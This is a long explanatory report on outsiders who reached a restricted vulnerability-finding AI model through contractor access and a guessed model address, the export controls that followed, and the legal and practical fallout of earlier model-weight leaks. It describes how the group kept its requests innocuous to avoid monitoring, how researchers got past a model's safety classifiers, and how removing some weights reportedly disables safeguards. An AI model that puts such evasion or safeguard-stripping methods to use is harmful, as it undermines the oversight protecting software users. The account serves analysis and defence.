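By launch day, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had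 working exploits by morning, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

A company can use the same ability to find and fix flaws in its own software, but fixing them takes longer than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. It expected many more fixes. In the meantime, anyone else with the model could look for the same flaws and exploit them.

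Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent this kind of misuse. It therefore tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for organisations with critical software.

### Who was supposed to have it

The 11 outside launch partners and the more than 40 other organisations totalled a little over 50, which Anthropic later rounded to about 50. News reports often mentioned only the group of more than 40.

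Many of these organisations had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. The public had also heard of the model before then, because Fortune had reported details that Anthropic left in a publicly accessible database.

The US government had uneven access. Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer that it had briefed senior officials before the launch (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). By late April the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, reportedly had the model, and the Treasury wanted it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, was still waiting, according to Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA*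 (2026).

### What Bloomberg reported

The story came out on 21 April in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The article relied on one unnamed person, who feared reprisals, and on documentation the reporters had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

According to the source, a handful of people had been using Mythos Preview regularly since launch day. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. The channel's members use bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that Anthropic and other developers have left publicly accessible.

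Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's description of how the group got in. One member did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, so had permission to use some of them. The group then used the format Anthropic had used for its other models to guess where Mythos Preview was online. They had learned the format from data stolen from Mercor, a company that helps developers train AI.

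In this version of events, the group needed both an approved account and a correct guess at the model's address. The system should refuse anyone without an approved account, even at the right address, and a contractor who has one may not know where an unannounced model is.

A developer can't rely on keeping a model's address secret if it follows a regular pattern, because people can guess it. The server has to check whether each account may use each model. If Bloomberg's source was right, permission to evaluate some models apparently gave access to others, so Anthropic or its vendor had either left out that check or made it too loose. The key that an xAI employee exposed in 2025 had a similar fault.

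The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not to do damage. Its members asked Mythos Preview to build simple websites and avoided security questions so that Anthropic would not notice them. They evidently expected the company to look for suspicious requests more than for unfamiliar users. If the reported dates are right, they went unnoticed for at least two weeks.

### The Mercor breach

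Mercor recruits people to train and evaluate AI models and works with several leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group called TeamPCP first compromised LiteLLM, a free program that lets software send requests to many companies' models. Another group, Lapsus$, then used the compromised program to get into Mercor, which it had chosen as a target.

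The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including the profiles and personal details of people Mercor had recruited. Mercor now faces several class-action lawsuits over this, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

Mercor also held information about its customers' models. Apparently the only part the Discord group needed was the format of the addresses, which would have looked trivial beside thousands of people's personal details. After a supplier is hacked, a developer will normally cancel any keys the supplier held, but it may not think to change how it names its models.

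Bloomberg, citing security reasons, did not name the company that had given the group's member permission to use Anthropic's models. It may or may not have been Mercor, which the published accounts connect only with the information used to make the guess.

### What Anthropic confirmed in April

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

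Bloomberg's source described the launch-day date, the guess, the group's motives and the group's access to other unreleased models, but the company confirmed none of these. The company also gave its reassurance about its own systems at the start of an investigation, before it could have checked everything.

Bloomberg's central claim was still fairly strong, because the group had demonstrated the model live to its reporters. The demonstration could not establish when the group first gained access or what it had asked the model beforehand. The source also had an obvious interest in describing the group as harmless.

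### What the August risk report added

More information came out four months later in Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August, one of its periodic reports on the dangers its models pose. The report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what Anthropic disclosed about contractors in the report.

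After a tip from an outsider in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at companies that prepare training data had used a security flaw to get an access key. The contractors used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks.

This is very probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the use of a contractor's access all match. But the two accounts differ on how serious the contractors' conduct was. Bloomberg's source described a person who already had permission to use Anthropic's models and made a good guess, while Anthropic found that contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key. Both may be true if the group used the key to get permission and the guess to find the address. In that case, the group did more than use access that one member legitimately had.

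Anthropic's finding partly supports the claim about other models, because the contractors had used more than one model that was not part of their work. It is less clear whether the others were unreleased.

The end of the access is also hard to date exactly. If Anthropic closed the route as soon as it received the tip, the group lost Mythos Preview by 30 April at the latest, 23 days after the launch, which could fit "several weeks". The route could also have been open before 7 April, since partners were already using the model by then. The number of people involved is equally vague. Bloomberg mentioned a handful of users and Anthropic mentioned a few contractors, but Anthropic's count may leave out members of the Discord group who were not contractors.

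The contractors got their key through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people chat with its models and rate the answers. Anthropic had earlier let contractors hold 133 million chats on these platforms without the filters that block help with biological weapons. It now admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. The missing filters led to that correction, since the Mythos access came later, but both failures happened on platforms that the company had overlooked when it assessed its risks.

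The writer Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for publishing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. In his newsletter issue *Anthropic Risk Report*, he was moderately reassured, provided the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't check this because they have Anthropic's description of the incident but not the records of what the group asked.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says the company found no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable, a related public model. This gives some reassurance about misuse and fits the source's story about simple websites. However, the group had chosen its requests to avoid attention, so Anthropic might not have recognised a harmful one.

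### What Anthropic told its partners and Congress

Anthropic's progress report on Project Glasswing, published on 22 May, described the flaws partners had found but did not mention the unauthorised access. Anthropic's security requirements for organisations joining in June might reduce the risk from partners, but the contractors had gained access through a different system. It is less clear how Anthropic tightened the vendors' systems.

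Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about other matters. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, complained that Glasswing partners had signed non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from warning others about serious flaws. For example, a hospital that found a flaw in its software could not warn a smaller hospital using the same program. Anthropic added exceptions, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

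In August another Democrat, Greg Casar, asked Anthropic about incidents involving its models' behaviour that it had disclosed in July. In a follow-up letter, his office called the company's reply insufficient. That correspondence did not concern the Discord group, and there seems to be no public answer to lawmakers about the April access.

### Claims that went beyond the evidence

Anthropic said it had found no effect on its own systems, but some news coverage made the incident sound like a break-in at the company. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". The Mercor data helped the group guess an address, but it did not by itself let anyone in. The article also said the worker had opened the model to colleagues, whereas Bloomberg's source had described members of a Discord channel.

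The group spread access to Mythos Preview, not the model's weights, and Anthropic could cancel that access. Readers could take the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, to mean that copies of the model were circulating.

The Next Web's April article, by contrast, made the access sound easier than it was. It said the group had apparently got in by guessing the address, although it also mentioned the contractor. Most people who guessed the address would still have needed an account or key that the server would accept.

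David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made a bolder claim to Fortune, saying that if a random Discord group could get Mythos, "it's already been breached by China". Chinese spies would have reason to try, and they have far more resources than a group of hobbyists. But the hobbyists included someone who worked on Anthropic's models. A spy agency would first have to obtain that advantage, and Lindner offered no evidence that one had.

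### Whether a leak was inevitable

Lindner also argued, more carefully, that thousands of people probably had access, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, by his count, and some of them were enormous. "It was bound to happen," he said, and each additional company would make it more likely. His reasoning is sound in general, and it also applied to LLaMA, which thousands of researchers received.

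The reported route ran through a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models, not through a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's own findings in August also pointed to contractors. Cutting Project Glasswing to a single partner would not have affected that route.

Lindner can answer this objection by counting everyone who could reach the model, whether or not Anthropic intended them to. That group was larger than the partner list because it included contractors whose work had nothing to do with Mythos Preview. But the remedy would then be to limit the contractors' accounts to the models they were evaluating, not to shorten the partner list. Limiting the accounts would have disrupted almost no useful work, whereas a shorter list would have kept the model from companies that needed it to repair their software.

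No leak by a Glasswing partner seems to have become public, even after the programme grew to about 200 organisations. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a leak among so many people is certain, because an employee who lent a login to a friend might never be caught.

Other security specialists blamed the way Anthropic had arranged access. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". He meant that a rule about who may use a model does little if the underlying systems let other people in. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software thought the publicity had contributed, because advertising a model as too powerful to release in effect challenged outsiders. This fits the group, whose members looked for unreleased models as a hobby and were probably drawn to a famous one.

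### The objection to SK Telecom

In April, unauthorised people gained access to Mythos Preview. In June, the US government objected to an organisation that Anthropic had chosen for access.

The 2 June expansion of Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile phone company. US officials believed SK Telecom had ties to China, and the White House asked Anthropic to withdraw the company's access. Anthropic complied immediately, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, which quotes a report by Wired.

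Officials also complained about how they had found out. They said Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations several weeks earlier, and the administration had approved it. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more but took several days to name them, and the administration began to consider export controls. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* and Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, both relay this account from The Washington Post. The two groups total about 161 organisations, close to the size of the June expansion, so the first list may have been a draft of it.

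Reports differ on how far the dispute had gone at this stage. The Post reported that officials considered export controls and held off once Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access, but Wired reported that nobody had threatened export controls at that point. Officials may have discussed the idea without telling Anthropic.

SK Telecom overstated its position when it denied having any ties to China, although its own business there is tiny. It had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. It also still listed an investment worth about $17 million in a joint venture it formed with state-owned China Unicom in 2004. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger interests in China, including in semiconductors.

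Concern about the parent company does not clearly explain why officials singled out SK Telecom, since the chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received access in the same expansion. Officials have not publicly explained their decision. They may have had secret information about SK Telecom, or worried more about a business that runs communications networks.

### The export controls of 12 June

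On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They have identical weights, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

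The reported trigger was a discovery at Amazon, unrelated to SK Telecom. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They asked the model to read a set of code and fix its flaws, and it found several vulnerabilities. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the administration himself.

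Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the demonstration the company had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of the month, acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. But it said every other model the company tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They agreed that models of this class were good at finding flaws but said the models were not uniquely good at it.

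White House officials said they imposed the controls as a last resort after spending hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), which cites Politico. The administration also said the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. A person close to the administration told Wired that the two disputes together had convinced the White House it could not trust Anthropic to protect its most advanced technology.

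That may explain the officials' mood, but the order did not mention SK Telecom, and the two reported concerns were different. Officials worried that Anthropic had approved the wrong organisation in SK Telecom, and later that the public could get past Fable 5's safeguards. A ban on foreign users fits the first concern better, since it would not stop an American from using the method Amazon had found. The ban makes more sense given the legal power behind the order, which covers technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency.

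The government did not publish an explanation. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked what risk the department had seen and whether other companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, 2026). In August a group of senators was still complaining about the "undisclosed national security concern" behind the order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

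### How the controls ended

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations attached to the letter. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick said the department had considered "diversion risks", the export-control term for technology reaching unauthorised people. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 organisations had been using Mythos models through Glasswing earlier that month. But Anthropic described the approved group as small.

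Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also more often blocked harmless requests from people writing and fixing ordinary code.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report any malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. It also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models for testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear which of these steps had satisfied the department, especially regarding foreign users.

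OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A developer may know more than a government about which companies need a model to repair their software, but less about which of them have dangerous connections. The public has seen too little of the government's evidence in the SK Telecom case to judge whether the government knew better.

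On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its wider set of American and foreign Glasswing partners. In October it began moving them into a larger programme with three levels of access, where security teams can apply for the level that fits their work. Anthropic does not seem to have said whether SK Telecom got its access back.

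## What happens to a model after it leaks

A developer can cancel access to a model it hosts, but once the weights have leaked, the developer can only try to get the copies removed. Developers usually do this with copyright takedown notices, and have used them to remove hundreds of web pages that offered leaked models, even though copyright may not cover weights.

### How a takedown notice works

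The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, protects websites from liability for what their users upload, provided they remove material when a copyright owner complains. Websites have good reason to comply, because a single claim of infringement can cost up to $150,000. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* sets out the process:

1. The owner checks that it holds the copyright and that nobody permitted the copying, then sends GitHub a notice under penalty of perjury.
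2. If the owner says a whole repository infringes, GitHub disables it. If only some files do, GitHub first gives the user about one business day to remove them.
3. A user who thinks this was a mistake can send a counter notice.
4. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to show GitHub that it has filed a lawsuit. Otherwise, GitHub restores the material.

GitHub checks that a copyright takedown notice is complete but leaves the developer and the user to argue over whether its claims are correct. A developer can therefore get a leaked model removed without proving that it owns any copyright in the model. But if the user sends a counter notice, the developer has to go to court or let GitHub restore the material.

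Users can copy a GitHub repository into their own account, and the copy is called a "fork". GitHub does not normally disable forks along with the original, so the copyright owner has to list each one. If the network has more than 100 repositories, the owner can instead swear that it has looked at a representative number and believes "all or most" of the forks infringe as much as the original. GitHub may then disable all the forks.

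### What the notices removed

Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub its takedown notice over the NovelAI theft on 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the break-in. The notice covered the repository that held the download links and a copy of Anlatan's server software, along with 23 forks of it. Anlatan said it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. GitHub contacted some or all of the repositories' owners before disabling anything, and it isn't clear how many repositories it removed. Removing all 24 would have taken down the links, but not the copies of the stolen models that people had stored elsewhere.

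Meta had a similar problem with LLaMA. On 20 March 2023, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about Shawn Presser's download script. The notice named only his repository but included the sworn statement about forks, so GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. These repositories offered a quick way to download LLaMA, but the weights were on Cloudflare's servers and in the torrent. Users had also put copies on Hugging Face, and Meta sent further takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a law article by Henderson and Lemley, reports that Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests.

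Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove leaked SDXL files from a repository that also held other models. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee multimodalart told the owner that the site would make the whole repository private until the leaked model was gone. The employee asked for a "force-push", which overwrites a project's history so that visitors can't recover a deleted file from an earlier version. The owner deleted the SDXL folder and could keep the rest.

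This removal achieved little, because Stability AI soon stopped restricting SDXL 0.9. According to a release log kept by Civitai (2023), a website for sharing image generators, anyone could officially download version 0.9 under the research licence by 9 July, within days of the leak. Two days later Stability AI required applications again but accepted all of them. Civitai had its own copy ready and was waiting for the company's permission to share it, so at least one large site held back without receiving a notice.

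Microsoft released WizardLM 2 on purpose in 2024 but withdrew it after a few hours because its researchers had missed a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

### The Claude Code takedowns

Anthropic tried takedowns on a larger scale after it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, at the end of March 2026. Claude Code assembles the instructions sent to the model and carries out the model's actions. The leaked code contained none of Claude's weights, but the episode is still a useful test of how well takedowns work against a popular leak.

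Anthropic's notice listed one repository and nearly 100 forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. GitHub said it did so because Anthropic had sworn, as Meta had with LLaMA, that all or most of the forks infringed. Many of the disabled repositories contained no leaked code and were forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintained so that people could report and fix bugs.

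Within hours, Anthropic cut its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the original total, and GitHub restored the others. Some widely repeated figures are misleading. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, written before the correction, relayed a report that Anthropic had removed more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations". Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, describes the reversal correctly but mistakes the number of repositories for the number of notices. The 403 repositories in Meta's case may also have included a few harmless ones, though a copy of a short download script is unlikely to contain much else.

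While the notices were going out, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had OpenAI's Codex rewrite the core of the program in another language, Python. The result, Claw-Code, received 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still available there a month after the leak.

Copyright protects the way a programmer writes code but not what the code does. Companies that want to imitate a program lawfully sometimes use a "clean room", in which one team describes the program's functions and another team writes new code without seeing the original. An AI tool that works from the leaked code has no such separation, so Claw-Code could count as an adaptation that needs Anthropic's permission, though no court has compared the two programs.

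Anthropic might also struggle to prove that it owns copyright in the original. Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, according to a figure Jenkins quotes, and US copyright requires a human author. In *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, the law firm Bean Kinney warns that people who rewrite leaked code still run a risk, because feeding someone else's code to an AI tool could break a contract or trade secret law even if the new program copies nothing.

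### Whether copyright covers weights

The requirement for a human author is an even bigger difficulty for weights. Henderson and Lemley compare training a model to commissioning a painting. The developer chooses the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office makes the same comparison when it refuses to treat someone who writes a prompt as the author of the resulting picture. Weights are also functional, and US copyright excludes methods of operation.

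The best argument that copyright protects model weights is an analogy to ordinary software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads a leaked model also copies the whole file, which looks much more like piracy than like borrowing an idea. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. This seems a good answer for almost all of a model, since developers can adjust particular behaviours by hand but training sets most of the numbers.

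A developer could instead claim that the weights are a kind of database of its training material, but it seldom owns that material, and the United States has no separate right in databases. The argument would also help authors whose lawsuits against AI companies claim that models contain copies of their books. The Copyright Office said in a May 2025 report that weights may infringe other people's copyright, according to Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update* (2025). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that a court might order a company to destroy copies of a model that had memorised books. Such an order would do little about leaked copies on other people's computers.

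No US court had squarely recognised copyright in weights by the middle of 2026. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, considers protection unlikely, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) agrees but notes that there is no settled precedent. Meta may have considered this legal uncertainty when people began to contest its takedown notices. After each counter notice, Meta had to either let the material return or sue, and a lawsuit could have ended in a ruling that anyone may copy weights.

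Anlatan was on firmer ground in its complaint about NovelAI, at least for the server software, which people had presumably written.

Developers may have better legal prospects in the European Union. Copyright there is also hard to apply to functional numbers such as model weights, but the EU gives a separate right to those who invest in making a database. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* calls this right a strong candidate for protecting weights.

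The Beijing Intellectual Property Court went further on 31 March 2025, when it ruled for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, against the company behind a rival app, B612. Both apps turned selfies into cartoon characters, and the court found that the models behind them had nearly identical architectures and parameters. It protected Douyin's model under unfair competition law rather than copyright, because Douyin had invested heavily in the model and the rival had used it without permission (National Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*, 2025). That September, China's Supreme People's Court included a case on model weights in a list meant to guide other courts, according to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). The Beijing court's reasoning would help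 a developer whose competitor built a product on leaked weights, but it is harder to apply to a hobbyist who competes with nobody.

### People who never signed the licence

A developer that can't rely on copyright can still sue for breach of contract. An approved researcher who accepted LLaMA's licence and then posted the weights would be an obvious target. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads the weights from a 4chan torrent hasn't. Henderson and Lemley add that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so later users may not know about the original terms.

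Knowing about a licence is not the same as accepting it, but a developer could argue that anyone who downloaded LLaMA in March 2023 knew that Meta had restricted it. Presser did. In the notes he published as shawwn, in *llama-dl*, he admitted that knowingly using someone else's private link might be illegal, but he thought Meta would damage its reputation if it went after people for trying the model.

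Some American courts might not enforce even a signed licence. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and courts disagree about whether this includes contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court upheld the licence on a software package because a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it accused Google of breaking its terms of use by copying them. The court held that this was really a copyright claim.

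A developer that forbids people to copy its weights might be in the same position as Genius. It would have a stronger case against a customer who had negotiated with it, especially one who had promised to pay, than against someone who had clicked through a form. On this point, Mistral would have a stronger case than Meta. Henderson and Lemley wrote that they knew of no developer that had gone to court over the responsible-use terms in such licences, despite clear evidence of misuse.

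### Trade secrets after a leak

In the United States, weights can be a trade secret if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret and they are valuable because others don't have them. Chambers' guide treats trade secret law and contracts as the main protection for weights. Unlike a licence, trade secret law can apply to people who never signed anything, if they knew or should have known that someone had disclosed the secret improperly.

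A public leak threatens trade secret protection because publicly available information is no longer secret. Recent rulings have been strict with owners who disclose their own secrets. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2025), a woman claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed while using ChatGPT. The court held that she had lost any protection by typing them into a service that had not promised confidentiality, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) and IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026).

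A developer whose model was leaked can distinguish its case from one where the owner disclosed the secret itself. If it protected the weights properly, it can still seek damages from the person who leaked them. But a stranger who downloads the model a year later has a good argument that it is no longer secret, because thousands of people already have it. That argument gets stronger the longer the developer does nothing about public copies.

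Some of the developers discussed here would have stronger trade secret cases than others. Anlatan kept NovelAI's code in a private repository, which would help its case. Meta sent LLaMA to thousands of people after checks that some of them found undemanding, so a court might doubt that its precautions were reasonable. Arthur Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed the miqu model "quite openly" would count against Mistral.

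### How leaked weights pass into other models

People who find a leaked model often change it and share the result. The most common method is further training. Merging takes even less effort, because it only averages two models, weight by weight:

new = α × A + (1 − α) × B

Here A and B are the weights at the same place in the two models, and α is the share that comes from A. Suppose that α is 0.25, and that two of the weights are 0.8 and −0.2 in model A and 0.4 and 0.6 in model B:

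first weight: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5
second weight: 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.4

People can merge a leaked model with another model by taking a weighted average of the two weights at each position. This works well only if the models have the same design and usually a common ancestor, because weights in the same position then do similar jobs. The merged weights differ from those in either original, so a website that searches for exact copies of the leaked file will not find the merged one. If the leaked model makes up 25% of a merged model, and people then merge that model in equal shares with two models not derived from the leak, one after the other, the leaked model's share falls to 12.5% and then to 6.25%. It is hard to say at what point the result stops being a copy.

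On 13 March 2023, ten days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, researchers at Stanford introduced Alpaca, which they had made by training LLaMA on answers from one of OpenAI's models. Anyone with a leaked copy could do the same. Another group of university researchers soon released Vicuna, a stronger chatbot also built on LLaMA. To respect Meta's licence, they at first published only the difference between their weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, they published 0.03, and users added it to their own copy of LLaMA. This kept Meta's weights out of the download, but people who had LLaMA from the torrent could use it just as well.

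The link between NovelAI's stolen model and later models is less certain. Many hobbyists believe that Anything V3.0, a free model for drawing anime that appeared soon after the theft, contains NovelAI's weights. Someone raised the copyright question on its Hugging Face page. Others merged Anything V3.0 into many later anime models, and few users of those models could know whether they contain stolen weights.

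A hobbyist merged the 16-bit conversion of the leaked miqu file with Midnight Rose, a model for writing fiction, and called the result Midnight Miqu. The two models were compatible because both came from Meta's Llama 2.

The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises companies to check where a model's weights came from and under what licences, particularly if somebody has modified them or passed them on. A company can do this for Midnight Miqu, whose name reveals its origin, but it is much harder for a model with an undocumented recipe.

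### The harm people predicted and the harm they found

After LLaMA leaked, security researchers warned of personalised spam and phishing. Presser doubted these warnings and recalled similar ones in 2019 about GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four years later, he wrote, nobody cared about GPT-2, and he expected the same of LLaMA.

He seems to have been mostly right about LLaMA, since no one has publicly traced a major fraud or attack to the leaked copy. But this evidence is limited, because a scam email doesn't show which model wrote it, and by the summer of 2023 criminals could choose from several open models. LLaMA may have contributed to a good deal of minor fraud without anyone being able to tell.

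The clearest harm came from the Stable Diffusion leak. The leaked model was already powerful enough to make the pornographic celebrity fakes that the AI Incident Database records. These fakes were easier to document than spam because they were public and showed recognisable people.

Criminals also used leaks to spread malware. In July 2023, Civitai warned that malicious files were circulating under SDXL's name and told readers to avoid an older file format, which can hide a program that runs when someone opens the model. After the Claude Code leak, criminals distributed password-stealing software disguised as the leaked code, according to OECD's *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026). People looking for a leaked file are easy to fool because they expect to get it from a stranger and have no official copy to compare it with.

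The leak also had benefits. Presser thought independent researchers should be able to experiment with the same tools as large companies, and the leak let them. Volunteers found better settings for LLaMA and shrank it to fit cheaper hardware. A week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run LLaMA on a laptop. It became one of the standard ways to run open models. Gerganov might have written it anyway, but it would have had far fewer users if only approved researchers had had a model to run on it.

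Both the harm and the benefit depend on how long people would otherwise have waited for a similar model:

| Leaked model | Date of leak | Similar model openly available | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 17 August 2022 | The same model, 22 August 2022 | 5 days |
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 137 days |
| SDXL 0.9 | Early July 2023 | The same model, under a research licence, by 9 July 2023 | A few days |
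| miqu | 28 January 2024 | Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | 81 days |

The wait was arguably shorter for LLaMA, since Christopher Manning of Stanford thought a better open model had appeared by June. The table leaves out NovelAI because the comparison is hard to make when some of the free anime models that later rivalled it may have been partly made from its stolen weights.

These short waits limit how much harm or good the leaks can have done. Without the leak, the volunteers who improved LLaMA in March could have started on Llama 2 in July. The leaks mostly changed who could use such models in the meantime.

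### Why a model withheld for its hacking ability is different

Presser thought models might become too dangerous to leak within the following ten years. He imagined critics asking whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, and answered, "No, but we're not there yet." Three years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

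The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 did not get its weights. If they had, Anthropic could not have suspended accounts or watched for suspicious requests. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would have offered little protection. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its safeguards.

The mild results of earlier leaks are a poor guide to what would happen if a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers leaked. LLaMA and miqu could not do this. They could help someone write a more convincing scam, but people could already do that themselves. Ten more harmless leaks of models like LLaMA would provide no evidence about the harm a model with that ability could do.

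The danger would arguably still be limited. Anthropic had already said that its publicly available Opus models could, like Mythos Preview, find unknown flaws on their own, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. Defenders could also have used a leaked copy to check their own systems. Open models catch up with closed ones "in only a few months", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), so attackers would soon have had something similar anyway.

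But those few months matter more for hacking than for spam. Anthropic was using them to give defenders a head start, and more than six weeks after the launch, most of the serious flaws it had reported in open-source software were still unfixed. An attacker with the weights could have searched for those flaws on private hardware in the meantime.

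## Ways to give early access, and what each costs

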